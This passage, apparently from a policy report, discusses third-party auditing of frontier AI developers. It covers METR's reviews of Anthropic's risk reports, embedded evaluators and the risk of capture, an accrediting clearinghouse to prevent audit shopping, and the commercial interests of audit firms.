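METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor limited to pass or fail would have had trouble expressing both findings.

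### Whether outside findings change decisions

An audit is much more useful if the company acts on it. Little public evidence could establish how often companies do, because outsiders rarely know what a company would have done without the audit.

METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. Anthropic may have heard METR's concerns privately before then, but the published review came too late for customers or regulators to use when those models were new. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 although Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment.

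There are also signs that outside reviewers influence developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. By autumn, Anthropic had given METR far more data, and METR agreed with the company about the overall level of risk. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic's chief executive had also called publicly for stronger outside assessment in September, and the company had signed the accord. The published record isn't enough to separate these causes.

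An agreement made before the audit would provide better evidence. For example, a company could promise to delay a release by 30 days if its auditor finds that a threshold has probably been crossed. Outsiders could then see whether it kept the promise. The schedule set under the accord includes a board committee to review compliance, but no such consequence for a bad finding.

### Whether to wait for better methods

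The case for waiting is that a certificate based on a weak method can do harm. Customers may rely on it, and the companies that hold it have a reason to oppose a better test. The UK government accepted part of this argument when it decided the market was not mature enough for process certification or accreditation to achieve their full benefits.

Audits can begin before anyone issues certificates, and it makes more sense to delay the pass marks than the audits. The government institutes discovered the faults in their GSM8K tests only because they ran the tests and compared results. The six companies covered by the accord also plan to hire auditors by 31 December, whether or not the methods are ready.

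Using Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, an auditor can report what it found and how much it had to take on trust. Desai similarly recommends that reports state their scope, limits and important findings, though neither approach ensures that people read the limits.

Cost is also a problem for small companies. The price of an audit at the lowest level might make a company with ten employees abandon its product, while a large developer would hardly notice it. Desai warns that pricing out small firms would leave gaps in the market, and proposes matching the requirements to the risk.

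### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding evaluators in a company, as Anthropic has done with METR, largely solves the problem of access. METR's finding about the August report depended on reading the private version and the data behind it, neither of which testing through an ordinary connection would have revealed.

The main worry is capture, meaning that evaluators come to see things the way the company does. People who spend eleven weeks in an office get to know the staff and may want to be invited back. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although developers give it access and free use of their models.

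These rules deal with money better than with access. An evaluator known for its work inside frontier companies needs them to keep letting it in, so it may soften a finding without being asked. METR's autumn reports are some evidence against this, since METR criticised Anthropic's wording and disclosed the redactions while its staff were still getting access. However, one case from one evaluator can't show how others would behave.

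Embedded work is also difficult to repeat. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. If one of them read METR's unredacted evidence and wrote its own conclusion, the public would learn whether two evaluators agree without seeing the confidential material. This improvement would take fairly little work, because the second evaluator would not have to repeat eleven weeks of interviews.

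### An accrediting clearinghouse

A clearinghouse between developers and auditors would accredit the auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so that no developer could choose or directly pay its own auditor.

A clearinghouse that assigns auditors and publishes their reports would help stop developers from shopping for favourable opinions. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each competent auditor has an independent 80% chance of finding it. A developer that privately consults four auditors and publishes the most favourable report has a 59% chance of getting a clean one. If the clearinghouse assigns a single auditor and publishes the report whatever the result, the chance is 20%.

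A clearinghouse would also reduce the influence that companies gain by paying for audits. An auditor with one large client may lose all its income if it reports bad news. If six companies fund a clearinghouse equally and one leaves in protest, the clearinghouse loses a sixth of its budget. That is still a substantial loss, and any company could threaten to leave a voluntary scheme. Public funding or a compulsory fee would provide more protection.

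A clearinghouse would need a basis for accrediting auditors. It could already check their skills and conflicts of interest, and require them to keep logs and report error. It could not yet check whether they get the right answer on a test of dangerous abilities, because nobody has a reference result to compare theirs with. A single clearinghouse might also favour one method and introduce the same mistake into every audit. It could reduce this risk by sometimes assigning two auditors to the same model and publishing the difference between their results.

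### The interests of audit firms

Many of the people asking for stricter rules on auditors would profit from those rules. Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and UKAS listed Schellman as one of the seven firms close to accreditation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

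This argument is sound even though its author benefits from it. If customers can't distinguish a three-month audit from a three-day one, they will tend to buy the cheaper one, and careful auditors will lose business. But the rules can favour some auditors over others. Requirements based on financial auditing would suit large firms experienced in checking records and controls, and could exclude a small nonprofit that is much better at finding out what a model can do.

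Desai acknowledges that AI assurance needs both kinds of expertise. One way to apply this would be to accredit people for particular tasks. An accountant could then certify that the retailer logged every change to its refund agent, and leave the question of whether the model can help with a weapon to someone who has shown the skill to test it.
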